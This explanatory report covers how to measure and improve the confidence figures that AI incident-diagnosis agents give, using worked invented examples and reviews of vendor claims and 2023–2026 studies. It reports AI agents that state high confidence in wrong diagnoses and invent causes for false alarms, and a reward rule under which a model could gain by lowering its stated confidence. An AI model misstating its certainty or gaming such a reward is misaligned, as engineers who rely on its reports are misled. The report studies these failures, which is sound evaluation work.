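AWS's labels describe a finding's place in the chain of causes more than how sure the agent is. A validated hypothesis becomes a "cause" or a "root cause" depending on how it connects to the incident, and an unconnected finding stays a "hypothesis". In AWS's example, an agent considers three explanations for a slow checkout and eliminates two. It declares the third, a nearly full pool of database connections, the root cause because the timing fits and nothing contradicts it. The agent would miss a cause that was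 not among the three. AWS says the agent flags ambiguity when the evidence is inconclusive, but does not say how much evidence is enough.

Neither AWS's user guide chapter *Autonomous incident response* nor its overview of the product, now called Ops Agent, defines a confidence figure. AWS may show such figures elsewhere, since a third-party summary of an AWS post from March 2026 lists root causes "with confidence scores". The summary also notes that the post discloses no evaluation results.

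Grafana's confidence figure is the most precise and the least explained. Its tool took 8 minutes to trace the incident to a new analysis feature whose database query had used up the available connections. The on-call engineers took 28 minutes to reach the same conclusion. The tool's report was headed "Root cause confirmed" but gave a confidence of 0.91, and Grafana Labs does not explain what remained in doubt. The diagnosis was right, but one success does not show that the figure was well calibrated, because an agent that was right only half the time at 0.91 would also produce plenty of successes to write about.

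Datadog's agent either commits to a conclusion or declines to. This avoids false precision, but customers cannot tell a near-certain conclusion from one that barely qualified. Datadog's reports page counts investigations and shows the average time to a conclusion, but Datadog does not mention a count of correct conclusions.

Some suppliers publish an overall success rate, which readers can easily mistake for confidence in a particular diagnosis. AWS claims that customers and partners using a preview of DevOps Agent reported 94% root cause accuracy, but it does not define accuracy, and the figure appears in a list that begins with "up to". Microsoft reports that its agent addressed the actual root cause in 75% of novel incidents after a redesign, up from 45%, as judged by the on-call engineer. An engineer can use averages like these as a starting estimate of how often an agent is right, but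 not to decide which diagnoses to doubt.

### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

An agent's confidence is calibrated if, among all the diagnoses it gives with confidence p, a share p are correct. With c for the stated confidence and Y for the outcome (1 if the diagnosis is correct, 0 if not), the condition is

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every p that the agent uses.

Suppose the agent in the invented incident has made 100 earlier diagnoses, and engineers have worked out which were right. These figures are invented too.

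| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Overstated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 39 | 65% | 25 points |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |
| All | 100 | 59 | 59% | |

On this record, an engineer who read "C-118, 0.9" should have treated it as roughly a two-in-three chance.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It sorts n diagnoses into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps by bin size:

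ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of diagnoses in bin b. With one bin for each stated value, the agent's ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so a team should also say whether the agent was overconfident or underconfident. Here it was overconfident at both values.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

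Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c − Y)².

A right diagnosis at 0.9 confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has 0.81. At 0.6, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 39 × 0.01 + 21 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 27.8, and dividing by the 100 diagnoses gives a score of 0.278. The 21 wrong diagnoses at 0.9 account for 17.0 of the 27.8.

An agent can't improve its expected Brier score by overstating or understating its confidence. If a diagnosis has a true chance q of being right and the agent states a confidence of c, the expected score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is lowest, and therefore best, when c = q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

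The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is how well the confidence figures separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 59 right and 41 wrong diagnoses, which make 2,419 pairs. The right diagnosis has the higher confidence in 39 × 20 = 780 pairs, and the two tie in 39 × 21 + 20 × 20 = 1,219 pairs. The AUROC is therefore (780 + 609.5) / 2,419, or about 0.57, so the agent's confidence figures of 0.9 and 0.6 separate right diagnoses from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

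The three measures can rank the same sets of confidence figures differently. For example, the agent's figures could be replaced after the fact in two ways, without changing any diagnosis. One gives every diagnosis 0.59, the share of all diagnoses that were right. The other replaces 0.9 with 0.65 and 0.6 with 0.50, the share of diagnoses that were right in each group.

| Figures | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
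| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As stated: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.278 | 0.57 |
| Always 0.59 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.50 |
| Group shares: 0.65 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.57 |

Stating a confidence of 0.59 for every diagnosis gives a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the agent's own figures, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which diagnoses to check. A supplier could still truthfully advertise an ECE of zero for such a product. The group shares are equally well calibrated and keep the little discrimination the agent had. AUROC depends only on the order of the figures, so it is the same for the group shares as for the original figures and would not have revealed the overconfidence.

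A standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy (1973), explains the Brier scores:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its share correct, here 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0415. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share correct and the overall share, here 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. The base-rate term is 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.2419, whatever confidences are stated. Always stating 0.59 removes the reliability penalty of 0.0415 and loses only 0.0054 of resolution, so the score improves.

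The base-rate term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between agents. An agent that is right 95% of the time can state 0.95 confidence in every diagnosis and score 0.0475. That is far better than any score in the table, but the improvement comes entirely from better diagnoses.

### Why the measurements are uncertain

A hundred diagnoses is a small sample, particularly after a team splits them by confidence. With 39 right out of 60, a standard 95% interval for the agent's true success rate at 0.9 runs from about 52% to 76%. The stated 90% is well outside that interval, so the overconfidence is unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.6, where 20 of 40 were right, the interval runs from 35% to 65% and includes the stated 60%, so the agent may be well calibrated there. The AUROC's interval, roughly 0.48 to 0.67, includes 0.5, so the record does not establish that the agent's diagnoses at 0.9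 are more likely to be correct than those at 0.6. Narrowing the interval at 0.9 to five percentage points either side would require about 350 diagnoses at that confidence.

Small samples also push ECE upwards. In each bin, the observed share of correct diagnoses differs from the true rate by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because ECE ignores their sign. A perfectly calibrated agent that gave 60 diagnoses at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6 would still have an average ECE of about 0.04. If it spread the 100 diagnoses evenly over ten confidence values from 0.50 to 0.95, with a bin for each, the average would be about 0.10. A team that switched to finer bins could wrongly conclude that its agent had got worse.

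Coarse bins can hide errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. This doesn't happen in the example, where the agent is overconfident at both values and merging them into one bin still gives an ECE of 0.19. If 32 of the 40 diagnoses at 0.6 had been right, however, the agent would be underconfident by 20 points there and overconfident by 25 at 0.9, for an ECE of 0.23. Merging the two values into one bin would then lower the ECE to 0.07, the difference between an average confidence of 0.78 and a share right of 0.71. Lin and colleagues note that the number of bins, and the choice between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of predictions, can change which of two methods looks better. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the predictions were binned.

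An agent may revise its confidence during an investigation. Lin and colleagues propose measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint, such as after every ten steps, because underconfidence early on can cancel out overconfidence later in a pooled figure. Later checkpoints include only the investigations still running, which are fewer and may well be harder, so their results need careful interpretation.

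An agent's calibration can change when the mix of incidents changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose that 40 of the 60 diagnoses at 0.9 were for familiar faults and 20 were for unfamiliar ones. The agent was right on 34 of the familiar faults but only 5 of the unfamiliar ones, which gives the total of 39. If unfamiliar faults rise from a third of these diagnoses to a half, the share right at 0.9 falls from 65% to 55%. The mix does change in practice, because teams fix recurring faults and build new systems that fail in new ways. A new model or a new set of playbooks can also make the old record a poor guide to the next diagnosis.

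The choice of which cases to record matters as much. If the agent had also invented causes for ten false alarms, each at 0.9 confidence, the team might have left them out of the record. The true share correct at that confidence would then be 39 of 70, or 56%. Investigations that end as "inconclusive" raise a similar problem, because an agent that abstains on its hard cases will look better on the rest.

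The labels may be wrong, and a larger sample will not correct them. In the team's sample, 65% of the diagnoses stated at 0.9 confidence were labeled correct. If engineers accept half of the wrong diagnoses they see, the correction from the previous section lowers that share to (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 30%.

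## Whether agents' confidence figures match how often they are right

The record of 100 diagnoses in the previous section was invented, and real records of this kind are scarce. The closest published equivalent is *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026), which compares a language model's confidence with its accuracy in diagnosing Wi-Fi connection failures on real company networks. Henry, Pradhan and Popovic work at Cisco, which sells network equipment. Their system is called PROBE.

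A packet capture records the messages, called frames, that a device exchanges with a Wi-Fi access point. Experts diagnose a failed connection by finding the frames that show where the exchange went wrong. Henry and colleagues used 87 captures. Two experts had separately reviewed 17 of them and one expert had reviewed each of the others, giving 104 capture-reviewer pairs. In the simplest version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each capture as text and returned a diagnosis, the supporting frames, a confidence between 0 and 1, and one of four verdicts: confirmed issue, plausible issue, insufficient evidence or no issue found.

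### The same confidence for easy and hard cases

Sonnet gave a confidence of 0.95 in 71% of its draft diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.1, a larger model that reviewed and rewrote the drafts, gave 0.95 in 86% of cases. Confidence figures that vary so little don't help much to separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, and Sonnet's AUROC was 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance. That estimate is imprecise because only about 17 of the 104 diagnoses counted as wrong, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.72.

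Henry and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.35 between confidence and correctness. If outcomes were scored simply as right or wrong, an AUROC of 0.57 would give a correlation of only about 0.1 on this data, so the higher figure probably comes from a graded score.

How overconfident the model was depends on what counts as correct. Henry and colleagues mainly compared the frames the model cited as evidence with those in a reference answer. By that measure, 83.7% of the single-call diagnoses were correct, so a confidence of 0.95 on every diagnosis would have been about 11 points too high. The model's verdicts were less accurate. Every capture contained a real failure, but the model reported no issue in 18 cases and insufficient evidence in 4, so it recognised only 79% of the failures. Against the verdicts, 0.95 would have been 16 points too high. In six of the 22 missed cases, the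 model cited exactly the right frames but did not recognise the failure they showed. Henry and colleagues left it to future work to check whether the diagnoses named the right cause, which is what matters most to an on-call engineer.

One capture stopped after the second of the four messages that set up an encrypted connection. The expert called it inconclusive. Sonnet concluded from the missing third message that the access point had rejected the device because of a wrong password. The agent in the invented incident made a similar mistake when it assumed the first page of the change history was the whole list.

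### A score built from evidence and agreement

Henry and colleagues built a replacement for the model's own figure. They ran Sonnet three times with different instructions and asked for three candidate diagnoses each time. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, gave an independent second opinion. A program then picked the best candidate from each run, took a majority vote, and calculated a score from four quantities:

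- *E*, evidence validity: the share of cited frames that exist in the capture, multiplied by the share of evidence items that the model marked as supporting its verdict.
- *F*, frame stability: the average overlap between the key frames from each pair of runs. Overlap is the number of frames that both runs named, divided by the number that either named.
- *V*, verdict stability: the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.
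- *A*, agreement between models: the average of two numbers, which are 1 or 0 for whether the verdicts match, and the overlap in key frames.

The score is

C = 0.75 × (0.4E + 0.3F + 0.3V) + 0.25A.

Suppose that all the cited frames exist and the model marks three of five evidence items as supporting its verdict, so E = 0.6. The key frames are {82, 88} in the first run, {88} in the second and {88, 90} in the third. The overlaps between pairs of runs are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and their average is F = 0.44. Two of the three runs share a verdict, so V = 0.67. Llama gives the same verdict as the selected diagnosis and names half of its key frames, so A = 0.75. The score is then 0.62.

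The plan was to accept diagnoses that scored at least 0.70 and send the rest to a person. In the test, scores ranged from 0.075, the lowest the formula can produce with three runs, to 0.625, with an average of 0.293, so no diagnosis would have passed. Scores were low partly because of a flaw in the instructions. The model often failed to mark any evidence as supporting a verdict other than a failure, which pushed E towards zero. The "96% auto-accept rate" in the study's abstract matches the share of final diagnoses that Henry and colleagues counted as correct, not the share that reached the 0.70 threshold.

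A score on the wrong scale can still put diagnoses in a useful order, but this one didn't.

| Confidence figure | Diagnoses | Share wrong | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet's own | Single call to Sonnet | 16.3% | 0.57 |
| Calculated score | Majority vote over three runs | 25.0% | 0.55 |
| Calculated score | Final version after review by Opus | 4.0% | 0.41 |

The 0.41 is based on only four errors in 100 cases, and its interval runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.68, so it is weak evidence that the confidence figures did worse than chance. The 0.55 is more informative because the majority vote made about 26 errors. Its interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.68 allows for a weak signal but not a strong one.

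The calculated score failed on the majority-vote diagnoses because the runs often made the same mistake. When the evidence was subtle, Sonnet tended to give a cautious verdict, and voting strengthened that tendency. A single call missed 22 of the 104 failures, while the majority vote missed 52, with or without Llama's opinion. High agreement often meant that the runs had all answered "no issue found", and that agreement raised the score.

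It is unclear how often the candidates unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. Henry and colleagues describe three cases in which all nine candidates reported no issue, but later describe one of the worst cases as a "plausible issue" verdict with the wrong frames. They also write that at least one candidate found the failure in every case that the vote missed. These accounts can't all be right, but the AUROC doesn't depend on which one is.

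Henry and colleagues consider the score's failure good news. They argue that Opus corrected so many errors that few remained for any score to predict, and that a low score is better read as a sign that the capture is ambiguous. Their argument fits the final diagnoses, but the majority vote left many errors, and the score did not predict those either. They also report no independent rating of how ambiguous each capture was, so this new use of the score is untested.

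The 4% error rate probably understates how often an unaided system would be wrong. Opus could see the human expert's notes when it wrote the final diagnosis. The reference answers came from a similar process, in which Sonnet wrote a draft, an expert supplied notes and Opus combined them. A diagnosis from the same models would tend to match that reference even where both were wrong. Because every capture contained a failure, the study did not test how confident the model would be about an invented fault on a healthy network.

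### Search raises confidence in wrong answers

In the PROBE test, Sonnet had no tools and read a fixed text of at most a few thousand tokens, whereas an operations agent spends most of its time making queries. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, studied how tools affect a model's confidence. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, either a search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics. They compared three versions of the model: one with no tool, one with instructions for using the tool, and one also trained to use it. For each dataset, they averaged each version's confidence over the questions that all three got wrong.

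| Dataset | Tool | No tool | With tool | With tool and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (factual) | Search | 0.88 (15.5%) | 0.90 (34.3%) | 0.95 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA (factual, several steps) | Search | 0.86 (18.7%) | 0.91 (22.4%) | 0.97 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Code | 0.97 (12.2%) | 0.92 (4.4%) | 0.87 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Code | 0.97 (15.7%) | 0.90 (5.8%) | 0.88 (19.8%) |
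| MATH-500 (easier maths) | Code | 0.97 (63.4%) | 0.91 (48.6%) | 0.89 (77.0%) |

Each cell gives the average confidence in those wrong answers, with overall accuracy in brackets. Search with training raised confidence in wrong answers by 7 to 11 points, and code with training lowered it by 8 to 10. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model becomes more confident because it has searched. Even with code, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was almost 0.9.

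Search didn't clearly make the model worse calibrated overall, because it also made the model right more often. On Natural Questions, the trained search agent had an ECE of 0.53. Xuan and colleagues give no ECE for the version without a tool, but if it was about 0.88 confident in all its answers and right 15.5% of the time, the gap between its confidence and accuracy was about 0.72. By the same estimate, the gap on HotpotQA barely changed, from about 0.67 without search to 0.70 with it. The study does show that an agent's wrong answers can look more certain after it has searched, which can make them harder for an engineer to spot.

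The comparison also used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so some of the difference could come from the subject instead of the tool.

Xuan and colleagues then tried to train the overconfidence away. They rewarded the model for both its answer and its stated confidence q:

- for a correct answer, 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- for a wrong answer, −β₂q²

The positive constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the confidence affects the reward. If they are equal, the expected reward is highest when q equals the model's true chance of being right. A correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the model can't gain by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

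That protection was necessary. A simpler reward gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the confidence, as in the Brier score. Under that rule, correct and wrong answers both score 0 when the stated confidence is 0. Training Qwen2.5-3B with this reward improved its calibration on Natural Questions, lowering its ECE from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

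Accuracy held up with the safer reward. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions not used in training, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.44 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.29 to 0.11 for Qwen3-4B. AUROC rose by 5 or 6 points for each model, so the training did more than lower every confidence figure. The training worked less well for hard mathematics with code, where Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on AIME 2024 only fell from 0.69 to 0.57. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Xuan and colleagues say they do not know how the effect changes with size.

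### Empty evidence changes what agents do

Uninformative evidence can also affect whether an agent chooses to answer at all. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, independent researcher Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 commercial and open models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal varied the market data supplied with the question.

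| Data shown (40 cases) | Share of decisions to answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

Aggarwal ran a further test on 24 cases to find out whether the models were responding to the information in the panel or just to its appearance. The models answered 24.5% of the time with a small panel of prices and two indicators, and 37.6% of the time with a full, genuine panel. They answered 38.3% of the time when the six technical indicators came from the wrong date, and 36.8% of the time when every number came from the wrong date. The false panels looked plausible and contained no contradictions that a model could have caught.

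In the 40-case test, the models' stated probabilities hardly changed between no data and a full panel, moving from an average of 4.7 points away from 50% to 7.7 points. Over the same range, the share of decisions to answer rose by almost 48 percentage points. Someone who monitored only the probabilities would have seen very little sign of that increase.

Aggarwal, however, counts any answer as a commitment, even one of 52%, though a client given a forecast of 55% hasn't been badly misled. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the commitment rate with a full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. In the 24-case test, three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the panel's effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, answered 4% of the time with the small panel, 63% with the full one and 71% when the indicators were false. Four models never answered, although one of them mostly produced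 output that the scoring program couldn't read. Both OpenAI models and Google's Gemma almost always answered, whichever panel they were given.

Most of the effect disappeared when Aggarwal told the models to first classify whether the question could be answered. They classified it as unpredictable 90% of the time at the full panel, and the share of decisions to answer fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough only reduced the share to 47.6%. The models could evidently identify an unanswerable question but often didn't use that ability unless told to.

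More data can often establish the cause of an outage, unlike next month's share price, so an operations agent has better grounds for answering. The closest parallel is an agent that has to choose between naming a cause and reporting "inconclusive". Aggarwal's results suggest that a screen full of charts could make some models more likely to name a cause, even if the charts had no bearing on the fault, and that the confidence figure might not reflect this effect. Nobody appears to have tested this with real telemetry.

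### Whether the results carry over to operations

Operations agents may be overconfident too. Their telemetry queries resemble searches, which raise confidence in wrong answers, and their long investigations give errors more chances to accumulate.

Querying telemetry only partly resembles searching the web. Telemetry is mostly exact measurement, while web pages can be wrong, and a badly written query returns an error, as faulty code does. Xuan and colleagues group API queries with search, and they group SQL, a database query language, with code. Operations agents use both kinds of query. But an agent learns from a query error only that the query was badly written. A valid query, like a search, returns data whether the agent's diagnosis is right or wrong.

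To get feedback on its diagnosis, an agent needs a test whose result depends on whether the diagnosis is right. In the invented incident, running the old checkout code on 5 connections would have been such a test, but reading the change history was not. Since almost all of the Kiro agent's tool calls only read data, its work is probably closer to search than to running code. A direct experiment would give the same agent the same injected faults with and without a test environment, then compare its confidence in its wrong diagnoses.

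Investigations take many steps. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 incident-response tasks built on real open-source software. Runs averaged 68 steps and 4 million tokens, and the best combination of model and settings passed 64.3% of the time. If one bad step ruined an investigation, and steps failed independently, an agent that got 99% of its steps right would complete 68 steps without an error only about half the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real agents can correct their mistakes and their errors tend to cluster.

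Compounding errors explain why long investigations fail, but they don't explain why an agent would be overconfident about them. An agent that succeeded 64.3% of the time and always reported a confidence of 0.64 would be well calibrated. Longer investigations cause overconfidence only if the agent's confidence doesn't fall as errors accumulate.

Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that agents' confidence doesn't fall enough as a run goes on. They measured confidence at checkpoints along real agent runs of up to 50 steps, using four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. They also found overconfidence at later steps that didn't show when they pooled all the checkpoints. This is more direct evidence for the concern about long investigations than the arithmetic of compounding errors. In PROBE, Sonnet gave its 0.95 confidence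 figures after reading a single short text, which suggests that length isn't the only cause of overconfidence.

Newer models may do better. Sonnet 4.5 and the small Qwen models are well behind the GPT-6 models that Bi and colleagues tested, and Aggarwal's 12 models differed so much that one model's result is a poor predictor of another's. But greater accuracy alone wouldn't make confidence informative, since a more accurate model could still give the same figure for every diagnosis.

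Very little evidence on this question comes from operations agents. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that investigates Kubernetes failures and posts its diagnosis in the engineers' chat channel. The agent named the right cause in all ten test incidents, so the test can't show whether a confidence figure would be lower for wrong diagnoses. Ten out of ten is also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%.

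Senja and colleagues also interviewed six on-call engineers, who trusted the agent's diagnoses but doubted the fixes it recommended. If that doubt is justified, a single confidence figure covering both the diagnosis and the fix would mislead engineers about at least one of them.

A limited search of research papers found no published calibration curve (a plot of stated confidence against the share of diagnoses that turned out to be right) for a deployed operations agent. The four suppliers' accounts in the previous section contain no such data either, though some companies may well have measured calibration privately. Large platforms probably run enough diagnoses to measure it. Senja and colleagues mention one operations platform, OpenDerisk, that processes over 60,000 diagnostic runs a day, and a fairly precise estimate at 0.9 needs about 350 diagnoses, less than 1% of that number. The main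 expense is having engineers diagnose those incidents blind.

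## Methods for producing better confidence figures

A team can improve a confidence figure by basing it on more information, such as how similar incidents turned out, or by correcting it afterwards using the agent's track record. New information can help separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, while a correction mostly brings the figures closer to how often the agent is right.

### LM-PACE: comparing a diagnosis with past incidents

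In *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe LM-PACE, a Microsoft system that estimates how likely another model's diagnosis is to be right. They published a later version of the work as *LM-PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Their best diagnostic model at the time, GPT-4 with similar past incidents to read, was right in 43.4% of cases. The wrong answers were often plausible. For example, when machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade, GPT-4 gave outdated firmware as the cause, but the real cause was a bug in how the operating system assigned processors to groups.

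The estimator needs only the incident's description and the proposed cause, so it works even when a provider hides the diagnostic model's token probabilities. It has four steps:

1. **Retrieve.** An encoder model turns each incident description into a list of numbers, and a program uses these to find the past incidents most like the new one. It keeps as many as fit in 3,896 tokens, about 15 on average, along with their recorded causes.
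2. **Judge the evidence.** GPT-4 reads the new incident and the past ones, without the proposed cause. It writes an analysis of whether they are enough to work out the cause, then answers yes or no. The program repeats this several times, and the share of yes answers is the first score, *c*.
3. **Judge the cause.** GPT-4 now also reads the proposed cause. It analyses whether the cause is truthful, fits the past incidents and is detailed enough to help an engineer, then rates it. The average rating over several attempts is the second score, *s*.
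4. **Combine.** A function turns *c* and *s* into one number, and the program divides the range of that number into bands, each with its own confidence level. It moves the boundaries until the share of correct causes in each band is as close as possible to the band's confidence.

When each band counts in proportion to its number of cases, the quantity that the last step minimises is the ECE. Zhang and colleagues searched 98,308 past incidents, set the boundaries on 2,000 others and tested the result on 3,000 more. (They give a total of 121,308 incidents, which is 18,000 more than these three sets contain.)

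| Version of the estimator | ECE on GPT-4's diagnoses | ECE on older models' diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges the cause only, fixed bands | 0.261 | 0.327–0.459 |
| Judges the cause only, adjusted bands | 0.157 | 0.156–0.219 |
| Judges evidence and cause, fixed bands | 0.118 | 0.112–0.176 |
| Full method | 0.082 | 0.053–0.084 |

The full method's ECE on GPT-4's diagnoses is 31% of the figure in the top row, which matches the reduction from direct prompting that *LM-PACE* reports. Much of the gain comes from asking whether the evidence was sufficient. When the past incidents offered little help, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right causes too low, and the program can use the first score to allow for this.

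Giving every diagnosis a confidence of 43.4% would also have produced an ECE close to zero. Zhang and colleagues did not measure AUROC, but a human check provides some evidence that the estimator can tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. People compared GPT-4's diagnoses in the 80–100% confidence band with the recorded causes and rated 86% as clearly similar or better. At least three people had to agree on each rating. The 86% is about twice GPT-4's overall accuracy, though the comparison is rough because the overall accuracy comes from a different grader.

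That grader was GPT-4, which compared each proposed cause with the recorded one. Zhang and colleagues set the pass mark using a sample that people had labelled. But the same model proposed the causes, judged them and graded most of them, so errors it tends to miss could make the estimator look better than it is.

The method is weakest on new kinds of fault because there are no similar incidents to retrieve. It can also miss a second cause. If the online shop in the invented incident had a history of slowdowns after connection cuts, those incidents would support C-118, and the estimator's input would not mention D-42.

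### Trajectory calibration

LM-PACE ignores how the agent reached its answer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a method developed at Salesforce that instead uses the agent's whole trajectory. HTC starts from the log-probability of every token the agent's model wrote. This value is zero for a token the model was certain to write and more negative for less likely ones.

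A program condenses these values into 48 features of four kinds:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next, including sudden drops
- how much token probabilities vary within a step
- confidence in the first and last steps
- the structure of the run, such as the number of steps and tokens

A logistic model then turns the features *x* into a confidence:

C = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit past runs known to have succeeded or failed. A penalty on large weights keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. One version, HTC-Reduced, uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained it on GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants, it kept about five of the 48 features.

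The researchers chose a simple model because labelled trajectories are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 trajectories from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks and other flexible models. This is a practical advantage because an operations team might collect a few hundred labelled investigations.

| Questions | Stated confidence: ECE | HTC-Reduced: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | HTC-Reduced: AUROC |
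| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

HTC also outperformed the simpler measures for all six models that Zhang, Xiong and Wu tried on SimpleQA, including GPT-4.1 and four open models. The ECE of 0.031 on HLE is less impressive than it looks, because HTC-Reduced's Brier score there was 0.090. An estimator that always gave 10% would get the same score if the agent was right one time in ten. HTC-Reduced's AUROC shows only a small improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones.

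On GPQA, the most useful features were mainly those for the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA they were a wider mix. Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained one calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, to see whether a single calibrator could work for all tasks. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 against 0.686. Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always giving a confidence of 50%.

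None of these tests involved operations work. HTC also needs token probabilities, which some providers don't expose, and it could have missed the gap in the invented incident because nothing there would have made the model uncertain about C-118.

### Adapting measures made for single answers

HTC needs labelled runs for training. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested confidence measures that don't need them. They ran five models on a general set of tool-use tasks and on simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms.

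One of the measures uses token probabilities. For a turn with L tokens, it takes their geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L),

so that longer turns do not automatically score lower. The scores for the turns then have to become one score for the run. If three turns score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, their average is 0.86 and their minimum is 0.60. Bouchard and Chauhan found no rule that worked everywhere. With GPT-4o mini, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecoms tasks, where the runs with higher scores were more likely to have failed.

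Other measures compare the original run with three further runs of the same task. Action-set consistency uses the same overlap measure as PROBE, but applies it to the types of action in two runs instead of to frames, and averages the result over the three comparisons. If the first run used metrics, logs and the deployment history, and the second used only metrics and logs, they score 2/3. For trajectory equivalence, a separate model judges whether each further run reached the same outcome as the original, and the score is the share that did. The agent's own model can also read the transcript and judge whether the run succeeded.

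| Measure | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own run | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs, six comparisons by a small model | 0.60 |
| Agreement between actions | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between outcomes | Three runs, three model calls | 0.69 |

Most of these averages are optimistic because, where a row covers several versions of a measure, Bouchard and Chauhan chose the best version for each combination of model and task after seeing the results. A team would have to choose in advance. The individual results are also imprecise, with a margin of error that is typically about 0.10 either way.

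Agreement between runs has the same weakness here as in PROBE, where several runs made the same mistake. GPT-4o mini succeeded in only 11% of telecoms tasks, and the AUROC for agreement between outcomes was 0.34. Most comparisons were between two failed runs, so agreement was a poor indicator of success.

An operations team can safely repeat the part of an investigation that only reads data, but repeating a rollback would change the live system. The team would also need to save the telemetry from the first run, because the system may have recovered or got worse by the time later runs start.

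### Training confidence to follow the evidence

All these measures judge a run once it has finished. An agent also has to decide during an investigation whether it has enough evidence to name a cause. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, train a model to estimate, before it answers, how likely it is to be right with the evidence it has. They require this confidence to be calibrated and also to change correctly as the evidence changes. For two sets of evidence, s and t, about the same problem,

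c(t) − c(s) ≈ p(t) − p(s),

where c is the confidence and p is the true chance of a correct answer.

Calibration alone doesn't ensure that a confidence figure helps an agent decide whether to gather more information. Suppose an agent is right 20% of the time when it sees one page of a change history and 100% of the time when it sees both. If the two cases were equally common and the agent always reported 60% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would give it no reason to fetch the second page.

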